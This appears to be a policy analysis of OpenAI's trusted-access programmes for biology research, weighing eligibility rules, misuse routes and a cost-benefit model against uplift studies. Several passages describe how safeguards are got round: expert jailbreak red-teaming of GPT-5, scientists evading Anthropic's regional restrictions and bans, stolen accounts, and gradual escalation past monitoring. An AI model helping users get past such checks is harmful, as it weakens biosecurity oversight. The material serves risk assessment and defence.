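### Individuals on personal accounts

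OpenAI's help page *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* limits trusted access to researchers "at approved organizations". The warning that blocked users see says that "eligible researchers" can apply, which sounds like an invitation to individuals. The help page also explains that the warning doesn't by itself mean OpenAI has found a breach of its rules.

Under the terms of Trusted Access for Biology Research, the customer is an "entity". A lone researcher also couldn't meaningfully provide the internal controls that OpenAI asks about, such as an anonymous reporting channel.

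Nobody has published a count of the researchers this rule excludes. In the forum thread *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, one poster claims that paying for research with a personal account is the most common arrangement in the life sciences, but gives no figures. The thread also shows how an ordinary university scientist can end up with a personal account. The US immunology student whose department sponsors one described a laboratory where some people have team subscriptions and others have individual ones, because most find it better to use several AI tools for different tasks.

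That student has a supervisor, an employer and a department that knows what the account is for. They still can't apply, because it is a personal account. If the university won approval, it could give the student access through its own workspace, so the student depends on an administrator thinking the application is worth the trouble.

Users whom OpenAI doesn't admit can still report mistakes by marking a response with a thumbs-down, though OpenAI warns that this doesn't immediately remove checks on an account. If the safeguards repeatedly block clearly harmless or authorised work, users can send OpenAI Support the exact warning, the model, the time, the request ID and a short description of the task with sensitive details removed. This may help someone whose spelling check set off a filter, but it won't help a virologist who wants the dual-use detail that OpenAI withholds on purpose.

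### Laboratories whose university has no contract

An institution without an OpenAI contract can't join the Life Science Research Special Access Program, but it can apply for Trusted Access for Biology Research.

GPT-Rosalind usually requires an Enterprise or Business agreement. In June 2026, OpenAI began offering an OpenAI-managed workspace to qualified organisations without an Enterprise account (*Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*, 2026). This could suit a small research institute with no technology department to run its own workspace.

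A forum user who says they are a virologist in Taiwan wrote that their university has no institutional account for setting up trusted access for biology and no budget to buy one. They use a personal account for their virus research and pay for it themselves. According to the post, the automated assistant in OpenAI's help centre kept repeating its advice to set up a workspace and apply, and the user could not reach a person.

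Under the published terms, the missing account shouldn't rule this virologist's university out of Trusted Access for Biology Research. But someone would still have to sign and accept liability on the university's behalf, and a university that has never dealt with OpenAI may see little reason to do that for one member of staff. If the help centre really kept sending the virologist back to where they started, OpenAI also failed to explain the one route that might have worked.

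### Which routes depend on the country

OpenAI limited GPT-Rosalind to the United States for about seven weeks, until the update that Tech Times dates to 3 June. IT Brief New Zealand's *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) reported the worldwide opening on 6 June. OpenAI had therefore already dropped the US-only rule when its September announcement ended the research preview.

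In July, csernab wrote that trusted access seemed to be available only in the United States, or to be difficult for individuals to get. The replies didn't address either point. The published terms of Trusted Access for Biology Research set no country limit, though csernab may have been thinking of GPT-Rosalind's original rule. The terms do support the complaint about individual access.

Applicants for trusted access probably still need to be somewhere OpenAI does business, as they do for its Researcher Access Program. That program gives researchers up to $1,000 of API credits to study subjects such as responsible use of AI, and OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* says applicants must be in countries its API supports. OpenAI has not said where the organisations it has approved for trusted access are, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a university in São Paulo has the same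 chance of approval as one in Boston.

The Rosalind Academic Plan is the one route that depends on the country, because OpenAI offers it only to laboratories at US universities. A comparable laboratory in Taiwan or Brazil has to apply for GPT-Rosalind through the ordinary route. The differences in access between countries are therefore now mostly financial and administrative.

The user who started the *Censoring policies* thread feared that restricting Codex and GPT-Rosalind to selected institutions would further disadvantage some scientists. They didn't say where they were based, but singled out scientists in Brazil, who already have unequal access to computing, specialised software and laboratory supplies. The user thought the tools could reduce those disadvantages. The argument is reasonable, but the user didn't mention a Brazilian institution that had applied and been turned down. A well-funded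 university in Brazil may also find it easier to apply than a small college in the United States.

### Proposals to verify individuals

The Taiwanese virologist suggested that OpenAI accept evidence such as an institutional website, a staff identity card or a work email address. These would be easy to check and available in most countries. They would confirm where an applicant works, but show little about what the applicant does there.

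The US doctoral student proposed a fuller check, repeated every year, with four parts:

- a background check
- proof of working in biology, such as transcripts or grant application numbers
- an automatic search for the person's published papers
- a questionnaire

The student added that OpenAI wouldn't need all four. Repeating the check would catch people who had left research, and papers are harder to fake than a job title. But a search for papers would count against new doctoral students, who may have published nothing. The student also admitted that background checks would be easier for US citizens than for colleagues abroad. If OpenAI required background checks, it could recreate, for individuals, the kind of national divide it ended for GPT-Rosalind in June.

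The proposal would establish expertise better than intentions, and a yearly check wouldn't show who was using the account in the months between.

OpenAI already runs some checks on individuals, such as the government ID check it required of applicants for the GPT-Rosalind preview. It collects more evidence about individual academics through a programme unrelated to biosecurity.

### ChatGPT for Academic Researchers

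OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Academic Researchers on 29 July 2026 (*Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, 2026). The company planned to give 100,000 researchers at selected institutions free use of its newest models through 2027, starting with 10,000 that summer. Each successful applicant could invite four collaborators from the same institution. According to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026), participants would get a year of access roughly equal to the $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan.

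By 10 August, OpenAI had more than 13,000 applications for up to 65,000 seats, and decided to fill the first 10,000 seats by lottery. If every application was eligible and used all five seats, those 10,000 would cover about 15% of the seats requested.

On 16 November, in *Broadening access to AI for scientists*, OpenAI raised the target to 200,000 researchers worldwide. It offered 50,000 new grants on a first-come, first-served basis, each covering the recipient and up to two collaborators. The new grants provide ChatGPT Plus, which is cheaper than Pro, so OpenAI is reaching more people but giving each of them less.

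The academic programme is open to biologists, but the July announcement included no change to the biology limits. OpenAI promised free models, higher usage limits, training, privacy protections and more than 75 life-science "skills", which help the model with work such as genomics and protein modelling. It didn't promise more detailed dual-use answers or fewer filters. Access to GPT-Rosalind is separate from the programme. Virologists who join should therefore expect the same blocks as those who pay.

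The pilot results don't show how often that happens. NDTV's *OpenAI Offers Free ChatGPT Plus To Indian Researchers For 1 Year* (2026) reports that about 20,000 researchers from 33 countries had joined since July. OpenAI's economists analysed more than 580,000 scientific messages from 1,819 of them and surveyed 251 participants. Respondents estimated that the same work would have taken 1.9 times as long without AI, but they were guessing about work they had already finished. The estimate also covers scientists in general, so it doesn't show whether microbiologists got usable protocols.

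The eligibility rules would also exclude some of the people who complained on the forum. Institutions must be degree-granting colleges or universities with a high level of research activity. NDTV reports that the programme is for faculty and postdoctoral researchers, who must have written a qualifying paper in the last three years, such as a preprint on bioRxiv. Students can't apply independently but can join if a successful applicant invites them, according to the University of Oklahoma's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*. The doctoral student who asked for individual vetting would need an invitation even for the free version.

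| Route | Can a researcher apply alone? | Where | Effect on biology limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | No | No country limit in the terms | Fewer restrictions, to an unspecified degree |
| GPT-Rosalind | No | Worldwide since June 2026 | Fewer restrictions |
| Rosalind Academic Plan | Only a laboratory lead, for the laboratory | US universities | Fewer restrictions |
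| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | Yes, faculty and postdocs at eligible institutions | Worldwide, with regional conditions | None announced |
| Researcher Access Program | Yes, with an active affiliation | Countries that OpenAI's API supports | None; credits for public models |

OpenAI is willing to assess individual academics when it gives away computing time, where a mistake wastes a subscription. A mistake in biology vetting could give detailed help to someone dangerous, so evidence that is enough to grant free computing time may not be enough to grant biology access.

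### Trusted Access for Cyber

Cybersecurity is a closer comparison, because the same knowledge can help someone repair a computer system or break into it. OpenAI's programme for vetted security work, Trusted Access for Cyber, can include individuals. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* invites "security researchers and teams" who need the company's most capable or permissive models for defensive work to express interest in an invite-only tier. OpenAI still chooses whom to admit, but researchers can ask without representing an employer.

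OpenAI may also handle a suspicious cyber request less abruptly, by sending it to a different model and telling the user which model answered. It can also withhold cyber answers outright, but the biologists on the forum described only a fixed warning or a delay.

A practical reason to treat the two fields differently is that independent security researchers can do serious work with a laptop, whereas someone who needs help with a failing virus culture should have a laboratory, which nearly always belongs to an organisation. This supports an organisational check for bench work with pathogens, but it is a weaker reason to require one for computational biology, which also needs little more than a computer. Much of what csernab wanted, such as debugging code and searching for papers, is also computer work.

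### Should access depend on an employer?

The main argument for organisation-only access is that an employer can continue to oversee researchers after OpenAI grants access. A yearly check on an individual does not provide this oversight. A laboratory head may notice someone working on an unexplained project, and the university can remove the accounts of people who leave, investigate complaints and report misuse within the 24 hours that OpenAI requires.

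An organisation can also be held liable, and its promise to cover OpenAI's losses gives it a financial reason to choose its users carefully. Few individual scientists could credibly make that promise. But a start-up with three employees and little money probably could not honour it either, and OpenAI publishes no minimum size for applicants.

Vetting organisations also takes less work than vetting individuals, since one review can cover hundreds of staff. The academic programme drew 13,000 applications in its first 12 days, and OpenAI had to start a waiting list. Thoroughly checking that many biologists individually would require a much larger operation, or an automated one that made more mistakes.

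However, OpenAI learns little about each user when it approves an organisation, because the organisation chooses the users. OpenAI could know more about a doctoral student who passed a background check and provided transcripts and papers than about many people with approved access. The current rule favours scientists whose universities have a willing administrator, which is a poor measure of competence or good intentions.

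Excluding individuals may also provide less security than it appears to, because researchers and attackers can both turn to open-weight models. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads the research organisation's work on AI and biotechnology, says her team found that such models were quite comparable to the leading commercial ones and that their safeguards were easy and cheap to remove. She still counts managed access among four lines of defence, alongside controlling materials such as synthetic DNA, detecting misuse early, and responding to an attack and tracing its source. She argues that every added difficulty helps, even though people can get around any single one. That is a reason to keep some vetting, though not necessarily through an employer.

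OpenAI could admit individuals to part of the service. A verified computational biologist might get fewer blocks on code, literature searches and work with ordinary human proteins, while detailed help with growing or altering viruses remained limited to supervised laboratories. That would address most of csernab's complaint at fairly low risk. The virologist in Taiwan would still need the university to sign.

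## How vetted access could be misused

When OpenAI relaxes its biology limits for an approved organisation, it relies partly on that organisation to prevent misuse. In the July 2025 ChatGPT agent card, OpenAI listed this among the risks that remained after all its safeguards, under the label "Controllability via Trusted Access". It wrote that the system's overall safety "depends in part on the effectiveness of that program", including participants' own safety and security controls. It judged the risk minimal because it would set strict access conditions and assess each applicant's biosafety and security controls. OpenAI repeated that judgement in the GPT-5 card three weeks later.

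### The evidence for "minimal"

OpenAI made this judgement before the programme existed. Both cards describe trusted access as a plan, so "minimal" was a forecast about controls that no customer had used. The tests in the cards examined the service that ordinary users get, and OpenAI reported no test in which someone applied under a false identity or misused an approved account.

One GPT-5 test gives a reason for caution about running GPT-Rosalind-5.5 without real-time filters that check its answers. OpenAI hired 19 people with doctorates in biological fields to look for jailbreaks through the API. In about 380 hours they reported 46 possible jailbreaks, and OpenAI thought three contained specific information of practical use in developing a biological weapon. The filter that checks GPT-5's answers would have blocked all three. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 was trained differently, so these numbers don't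 apply to it, but the test shows that the filter caught answers that GPT-5's training didn't prevent.

OpenAI cited biosafety controls as a reason for its judgement, but they hardly appear in its 2026 criteria. The risk may still be small, though OpenAI hasn't published evidence that would show this.

### Why expert users matter

The second route to harm in OpenAI's threat model is an AI directly helping experts with known threats. Specialists advising OpenAI identified this route, which falls between the company's two thresholds because High concerns novices and the expert part of Critical concerns novel threats.

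OpenAI withholds detailed dual-use help from ordinary users, which provides much of the protection against malicious experts because it limits them as much as novices. Vetted customers of the 2025 programme were supposed to get that help. If one of them were a malicious expert, OpenAI would have to rely on the vetting, the block on weaponization assistance and whatever monitoring continued after approval.

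The weaponization block is narrow. OpenAI classes help with designing, modifying or growing a virus as dual-use, because vaccine developers need it too.

The outside experts who assessed ChatGPT agent in 2025 thought it would particularly help graduate students and researchers from other disciplines who had laboratory experience. An approved university would probably give access to many people like that. OpenAI's newer models are more capable than the one the experts assessed.

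A senior virologist may gain less from access, because she could do much of the work unaided. The next section covers trials that measure how much models add to what people can do on their own.

### False or borrowed affiliations

An applicant could invent an employer or claim to represent a real one without its knowledge. OpenAI's identity and business checks should catch crude attempts, and a false answer on the form breaches the contract. A possible breach claim may deter a university with a reputation and assets to lose, but it would do little to deter someone who applied under a false name.

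Real institutions that conceal the purpose of their research are harder to detect. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases of scientists who used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. In one, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Some information in the application suggested that civilian researchers were behind the project, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. Similar research could help develop vaccines, but Anthropic investigated because of the combination of subject and institution.

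The request had come through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026. The operator regained access within days, and the research continued with Claude's help on editing.

Anthropic says the people in all five cases are working scientists and that it is not claiming they intended harm. The headlines were more alarming in The New York Times (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*) and CBS News (*Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*), though CBS News also reported Anthropic's caveat about intent.

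Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's reading of the cases because it withheld the names of the institutions, the countries and some details of the research. The report also supports a policy that Anthropic had already adopted. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says the company launched its Fable 5 model with almost all biology queries blocked because it was worried about dual-use capabilities. The report is still unusually detailed evidence of what happens on an AI company's service, and Anthropic admits in it that its safeguards let some of the work through.

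None of the five cases involved a vetted user, so they aren't evidence that a vetting programme failed. The scientists reached Claude by getting round Anthropic's regional restrictions. OpenAI might well have rejected them over their location or a sanctions check. But several met some of OpenAI's published criteria, such as having an institution with a relevant mission and a plausible scientific purpose. One application described high-containment facilities. If the same scientists had worked in a country that OpenAI serves, its reviewers would have had to notice a problem with the research itself or its funding.

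An applicant can also be honest but mistaken about the purpose of their work. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet programme that employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons. Most of them thought their work was basic or defensive because nobody had told them the programme's overall aim. A scientist in that position could sincerely declare a beneficial purpose and pass an identity check.

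### Vetted insiders with bad intentions

The insider-risk controls and misconduct channels that OpenAI asks for depend on a colleague or manager noticing something wrong. In a company of three people, the person named to oversee access could also be the one misusing it.

The best-known American case is the anthrax letters of 2001, which were sent to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI later concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, had acted alone. Ivins died in 2008 before prosecutors had charged him, so the case never went to trial.

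The FBI's scientific argument relied on genetic similarities between the spores in the letters and a flask that Ivins kept. In 2011 a committee of the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, reviewed that science. It found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the flask being the source, but that the link was weaker than the Justice Department had claimed. The scientific evidence alone, it concluded, could not definitively establish where the spores came from. The committee did not assess the rest of the investigation or decide whether Ivins was guilty.

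It is therefore uncertain who sent the letters. But the committee agreed that the spores belonged to a strain that researchers used, so the material probably came from a laboratory or from someone with access to one.

An OpenAI-style review would probably have approved Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters. He studied anthrax vaccines at a government biodefence laboratory, so his work fitted its mission. The FBI pointed to long hours he had spent alone in the laboratory at night before the letters were posted. A manager who checked access records might have asked about them, but scientists often work late. A panel of behavioural experts later reported that his medical history contained grounds for refusing him a security clearance, which his employer had not pursued. OpenAI suggests background checks "where appropriate" but leaves them to the customer.

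The letters show that affiliation and expertise don't guarantee good intentions. But they had nothing to do with AI, and according to the FBI the attacker was an expert who did not need a model's help, so they aren't evidence that a chatbot would have made the attack worse.

Even rare bad intentions become more likely as a programme grows. If each user independently has the same small chance of wanting to cause harm, then:

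chance of at least one malicious user = 1 − (1 − chance per user)^(number of users)

Suppose, for illustration, that each user has a one in 100,000 chance of being malicious. A programme with 1,000 users would then have about a 1% chance of including a malicious person, and one with 20,000 users about an 18% chance. The chance of an attack would be lower, because that person would still need materials, equipment and enough skill. But a risk that was minimal for a few institutions in 2025 may not stay minimal if OpenAI approves many large universities. OpenAI has not published the number of users.

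If an insider openly asked for help with a weapon, the model should refuse, and the request might expose them. A careful insider would have little reason to mention a weapon, because most of the help they wanted could pass as ordinary work.

### Stolen accounts

Someone who steals an approved login avoids the vetting. OpenAI lists account takeover in its threat model as a weakness attackers might exploit. The contract terms require customers to tell OpenAI within 24 hours about suspected or actual unauthorised access, and OpenAI can then suspend the account.

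That duty helps only once somebody suspects a theft. In the cybercrime section of its September report, Anthropic describes criminals who stole AI access keys through a company's software suppliers and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. That case didn't involve biology or vetted access, but it shows that a stolen AI credential can keep working for weeks.

A stolen account could also give detailed answers to a novice, and OpenAI's High threshold is about help to novices. OpenAI limits GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to qualified scientists, research institutes and government partners with strong security and governance, but this keeps novices out only while the approved users control their accounts. An organisation can reduce this risk by giving access to few people. Joining a workspace does not automatically bring access to GPT-Rosalind, which helps a little.

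A thief's questions might also stand out less than they would on an ordinary account. Detailed questions about growing viruses would be unusual from a retail company but normal from a vaccine institute.

### Approved work that becomes dangerous

A project can change direction without anyone lying. The postdoc might begin by fixing her failing virus cultures, then ask why some variants grow better, and later want to create such variants herself.

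OpenAI limits customers to the research in their approved applications. But an application can describe a whole research programme, and a postdoc may sincerely believe that her new project is still vaccine research. OpenAI bars dangerous gain-of-function research from Rosalind Biodefense, which gives reviewers a clearer rule to enforce. The terms of Trusted Access for Biology Research do not exclude such research.

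In both 2025 system cards, OpenAI considered whether ordinary users could escalate gradually by asking for slightly more detail each time or combining harmless answers from different conversations. It rated the risk low because novices in its quiz study had gained little from ChatGPT agent. That study doesn't cover vetted users, who may have years of training and can get answers that the quiz participants could not.

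Three of Anthropic's cases show how hard it is to judge research by its stated purpose:

- A grant application proposed work on how a family of viruses disables the immune system, with the aim of weakening a virus. Claude drafted it in about an hour. Anthropic notes that the knowledge would be equally useful to someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen the same ability.
- A researcher used Claude to build a collection of venom molecules and a system for improving them. The goal was to develop painkillers and other medicines, but the collection also covered targets linked to paralysis.
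- Another researcher redesigned toxins for a national research programme, mostly for therapeutic purposes, and told Claude to keep the descriptions of some of them vague in progress reports.

Anthropic's filters let most of this through by design, because they are mainly meant to keep novices from getting known weapons. OpenAI's block on weaponization assistance would probably have allowed much of it too, since each project had a plausible medical use.

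If the postdoc's project reached the lab, her institute's biosafety committee might stop it. The two toxin projects took place largely on computers, where that kind of review is less likely to apply. In the third case, the progress reports left out information that was in the conversations. A customer's named supervisor who relied on researchers' summaries could miss similar information.

### Monitoring after approval

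OpenAI expected to detect attackers because they would probe the model for weeks or months, but attackers are more likely to do that when the model keeps refusing. A vetted user gets the detailed dual-use answer the first time, so they have less need to rephrase a question or test the model's limits, and they trigger fewer refusals that could attract a reviewer's attention.

OpenAI also monitors GPT-Rosalind's Research tier less strictly than its Discovery tier because Research customers have passed an extra review. If OpenAI wrongly approves an organisation for the Research tier, it is less likely to notice afterwards, and this is the tier where a mistake could matter most.

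According to the GPT-5 card, OpenAI recommends that API customers label their individual users after it sees repeated requests for harmful biological information, and it may revoke their access if they refuse. An organisation with vetted access could label its users from the start, which would make it much easier to trace misuse to a stolen login or a malicious insider.

Some business customers have a Zero Data Retention agreement, under which OpenAI does not keep what the model writes for them. A drug company might want one to protect an unpublished discovery. OpenAI still screens these customers' answers for potentially harmful biological and chemical information and can act when it finds any. But if a customer reported a suspicious employee in June, OpenAI could not reread the answers that person received in March to see whether the work had changed direction. Gradual escalation would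 be especially hard to detect, since each answer might look acceptable when OpenAI screened it.

OpenAI described this arrangement for API customers in general. The same card's passage on the Life Science Research Special Access Program doesn't specify whether vetted customers can have it too. If OpenAI let an organisation use GPT-Rosalind-5.5 without retention, the later misuse checks that replace real-time blocking on that model would have to work without a stored record of the answers.

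Some of the activity Anthropic investigated had passed through services that kept no data. Anthropic argues from its cases that safe access to advanced biology help requires evidence about users and their institutions, as well as enough retained data to identify misuse. It criticises access without records, but thinks trusted access is the only safe way to offer the most advanced biology capabilities. Vetting also makes a ban harder to evade. The platform operator in Anthropic's first case returned within days under new identities, whereas an organisation that lost approved access would have to pass another review.

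A stored record of unpublished pathogen research would be valuable to a thief, and some companies might refuse to use a service that kept one. As a compromise, OpenAI could keep biology conversations for a fixed period and let only a small review team open them.

OpenAI could also test its monitoring. Its 2025 enforcement test used people who were openly trying to extract dangerous material. In a harder test, specialists at a cooperating laboratory would get approved accounts. Most would do ordinary work, while a few would be asked to pursue an agreed harmless stand-in for a forbidden project. OpenAI could then measure how many of those few it caught, how long that took and how many of the others it wrongly flagged.

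## Weighing scientific benefit against misuse risk

Vetting cannot exclude every malicious insider or stolen login, so OpenAI takes some risk whenever it gives a laboratory fuller answers. Whether that risk is worthwhile depends on how much the laboratory's research gains, how likely misuse is, and how much the model would help an attacker. A short formula shows how these quantities combine and how much the answer depends on the ones nobody has measured.

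### The net gain from one laboratory

Suppose OpenAI gives a vetted laboratory fuller biology answers for one year. Compared with leaving it on the ordinary limits, the expected net gain is:

net gain = b − c − p × u × H

- **b** is the value of the extra research.
- **c** is the cost of vetting and monitoring the laboratory.
- **p** is the chance that someone tries to misuse the laboratory's access for an attack that year.
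- **u** is the added chance that the attempt succeeds because of the fuller answers. If an attacker would succeed 3% of the time without them and 4% with them, u is 1%.
- **H** is the harm from a successful attack, in dollars.

The following numbers are invented. Let b be $50,000, which a ten-person laboratory would gain if each person cost $100,000 a year and the fuller answers saved 5% of their time. Let c be zero, u be 1% and H be $1 trillion, the scale of a severe epidemic. The access is then worth giving only if p is below this level:

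break-even p = (b − c) ÷ (u × H) = $50,000 ÷ $10 billion = 1 in 200,000

If u is 0.1%, the break-even p is 1 in 20,000. The table gives the net gain per laboratory-year for a range of values, with b, c and H unchanged.

| Chance of attempted misuse (p) | u = 1% | u = 0.1% | u = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | +$40,000 | +$49,000 | +$49,900 |
| 1 in 100,000 | −$50,000 | +$40,000 | +$49,000 |
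| 1 in 10,000 | −$950,000 | −$50,000 | +$40,000 |

Doubling b or halving u would double the break-even p. But an economist could probably estimate b for a particular laboratory to within a factor of a few, whereas reasonable people could disagree about p and u by a factor of 100.

H, the average damage from a successful attack, is also uncertain. It may be far less than $1 trillion, since the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people. If H were $10 billion, the break-even p at u = 1% would rise to 1 in 2,000.

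The cost of vetting matters much less. A review costing $10,000 a year would lower the break-even p only from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 250,000. If that review cut p from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million, it would avoid $90,000 of expected harm at u = 1%.

### One policy for everyone, or tiers

OpenAI could apply the strict limits to everyone, remove them for everyone, or loosen them only for vetted laboratories. The same formula can compare the three policies if it also covers ordinary users, who would gain much less from detailed laboratory help.

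Suppose an ordinary user would gain $50 a year from the loose policy, and one user in a million would attempt an attack. With u at 0.1%, the expected harm is $1,000 per user, so the policy produces a net loss of $950 per user. If scientists are no more trustworthy than anyone else, a ten-person laboratory has a p of about 1 in 100,000 and an expected harm of $10,000, but it gains $50,000.

With 1,000 laboratories and a million ordinary users, the totals are:

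- **Strict for everyone:** zero, because nobody gains and nobody adds risk.
- **Loose for everyone:** a gain of $40 million from the laboratories and a loss of $950 million from the other users.
- **Vetted tiers:** a gain of $40 million.

Tiered access is the better option here because scientists gain far more per person than other users do. This would hold even if vetting only confirmed that applicants did real biology and could not detect bad intentions. That is a better argument for OpenAI's current criteria than the claim that they identify safe people, which is harder to support.

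The ranking changes with u, though. At 1%, each laboratory loses $50,000 and the strict policy is best. At 0.001%, the expected harm from an ordinary user falls to $10, less than the $50 gain, and the loose policy is best. All three policies are therefore defensible until someone narrows the range for u.

### How much AI adds to an attacker's chances

The most direct evidence on u is a randomised trial of 153 novices, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The participants had little laboratory experience and worked alone for eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the companies' safety classifiers off, and the other 76 to use the internet without chatbots.

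The tasks modelled the reconstruction of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the chatbot group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three, a difference that chance could easily explain.

The chatbot group did better on partial measures. More of its members reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. After pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that chatbots multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4 (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62).

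The formula uses the difference between two probabilities, and the trial is much less informative about that. For the three core tasks together, the researchers' model gave a multiplier of 1.32 (range 0.69 to 2.35). Applied to the internet group's 6.6%, it implies an increase of about 2 percentage points, with a range from a 2-point decrease to a 9-point increase. An attacker would also have to obtain materials, produce a dangerous agent and use it. If the chance of doing all this were one in ten, the 2-point increase would give a u of 0.2%, which lies between the values in the invented example.

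A trial would need about 10,000 people in each group to reliably detect a one-percentage-point rise from 6.6%. Recruitment for *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares a pre-release model with internet access on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, was far below that. More than 7,000 invitations yielded 527 usable test teams, spread over four fields and three groups, or about 44 teams per group in each field.

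A repeat of the Hong trial with newer models might find a larger effect. Participants used models from mid-2025, and GPT-5 arrived only partway through. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports an analysis of their conversations by SecureBio and RAND. The chatbots had often given wrong advice, for example about which pieces of DNA to use. The 2026 models that SecureBio and RAND tested gave more accurate advice, although more accurate text would not teach everyone to handle cells. Participants in both of the trial's groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single chatbot.

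Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that this hands-on skill, known as tacit knowledge, is a weak defence because the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Many people have assumed that it would stop novices. The Hong trial gives the paper's argument some support, since more than half of the internet-only novices learned to grow cells, a higher share than the researchers had expected. But nearly all of them failed to finish the full sequence.

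Chatbots help novices much more with computer-based tasks than with bench work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with chatbots also beat experts who had worked without them. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information.

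The novices often scored lower than the chatbots alone, so they weren't using the models well. The study is small. Ten people without a science background did the written tasks, and 47 people with a science background did the coding tasks. An attack also takes more than knowing the right answers.

**Vetted users.** Neither study determines u for OpenAI's approved organisations, whose staff are not novices. No published trial seems to have measured how much AI adds to trained biologists' bench work. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts may gain more because they can ask precise questions and recognise wrong answers. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) adds that specialists in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge.

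A large multiplier for novices can still mean a small u. If chatbots raised a novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.4%, they would quadruple it but add only 0.3 percentage points. Raising an expert's chance from 40% to 45% would add 5 points, nearly 17 times as much. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase* reports that Filippa Lentzos, a specialist in science and international security at King's College London, considers organisations that already have laboratories and experts the more immediate danger and thinks AI amplifies their expertise. But an expert who would have succeeded anyway gains nothing, so u could also be close to zero for the most skilled.

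*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people what the Hong trial implied for the risk of an outbreak. Thirty were superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, and the rest were experts in biosecurity or virology. Before they saw the results, they typically predicted that 27% of the chatbot group would finish the core tasks, about five times the real figure. The virologists overestimated the most.

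The forecasters also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion of damage. Their median estimate was 0.3% before they learned the trial's results and 0.2% afterwards. It was 0.7% for a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of the chatbot group and 5% of the internet group succeeded.

That last figure allows a rough estimate of the loose policy's expected harm. An extra 0.4 percentage points of risk, multiplied by $1 trillion, is $4 billion a year. Matching that would take 80,000 laboratory-years worth $50,000 each. The forecasters were judging chatbots that help novices everywhere, so the estimate has little bearing on a programme for a few hundred vetted institutions.

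### How often people try

On 25 July 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make and use biological weapons and poisons, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). The requests increased after OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT in summer 2025. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that some users got step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought high-school biology students could follow.

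OpenAI banned the users' accounts but did not tell the police. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*, OpenAI replied that it trains its models to refuse such requests and reports conversations when it identifies an imminent and credible risk of harm. People had also sent similar requests to Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok.

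The report shows that demand exists, but the hundreds of requests can't be counted as hundreds of attempted attacks. According to Mediafax's Romanian summary of the *WSJ* report, people familiar with the exchanges could not tell whether users were trying to make weapons or only testing the chatbots. One user who asked about a poison had also mentioned killing their parents, which suggests real intent to commit murder but not to start an epidemic. Multiplying a p that includes poisoners by an H of $1 trillion would greatly overstate the risk.

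OpenAI claimed in June 2026 that more than 900 million people used its AI each week. If 500 of them had asked for this kind of help, the rate would be roughly 1 in 1.8 million. The number of people with bad intentions could be higher, because careful ones would hide their purpose, or much lower, because many of the 500 were probably curious or testing the system.

More recent figures don't improve the estimate. On 30 October, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. As Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out, the company gave no breakdown, so it is unknown how many concerned biology.

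The evidence on misuse risk from vetted laboratories is a handful of cases. Anthropic's five cases, described in the previous section, involved professionals whose intentions are uncertain. In India, police investigated a suspected plot in which a doctor and others allegedly used chatbots and AI search tools to learn about a toxin. Digi24 notes that it is unclear whether the AI's answers helped. These cases show that trained people sometimes seek dangerous help, but nobody knows how many trained people the cases are drawn from, so they can't be used to calculate a rate.

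OpenAI could not establish p by waiting, either. After a run of years without any misuse, statisticians can be about 95% confident that the yearly chance is below:

upper limit for p = 3 ÷ number of laboratory-years without misuse

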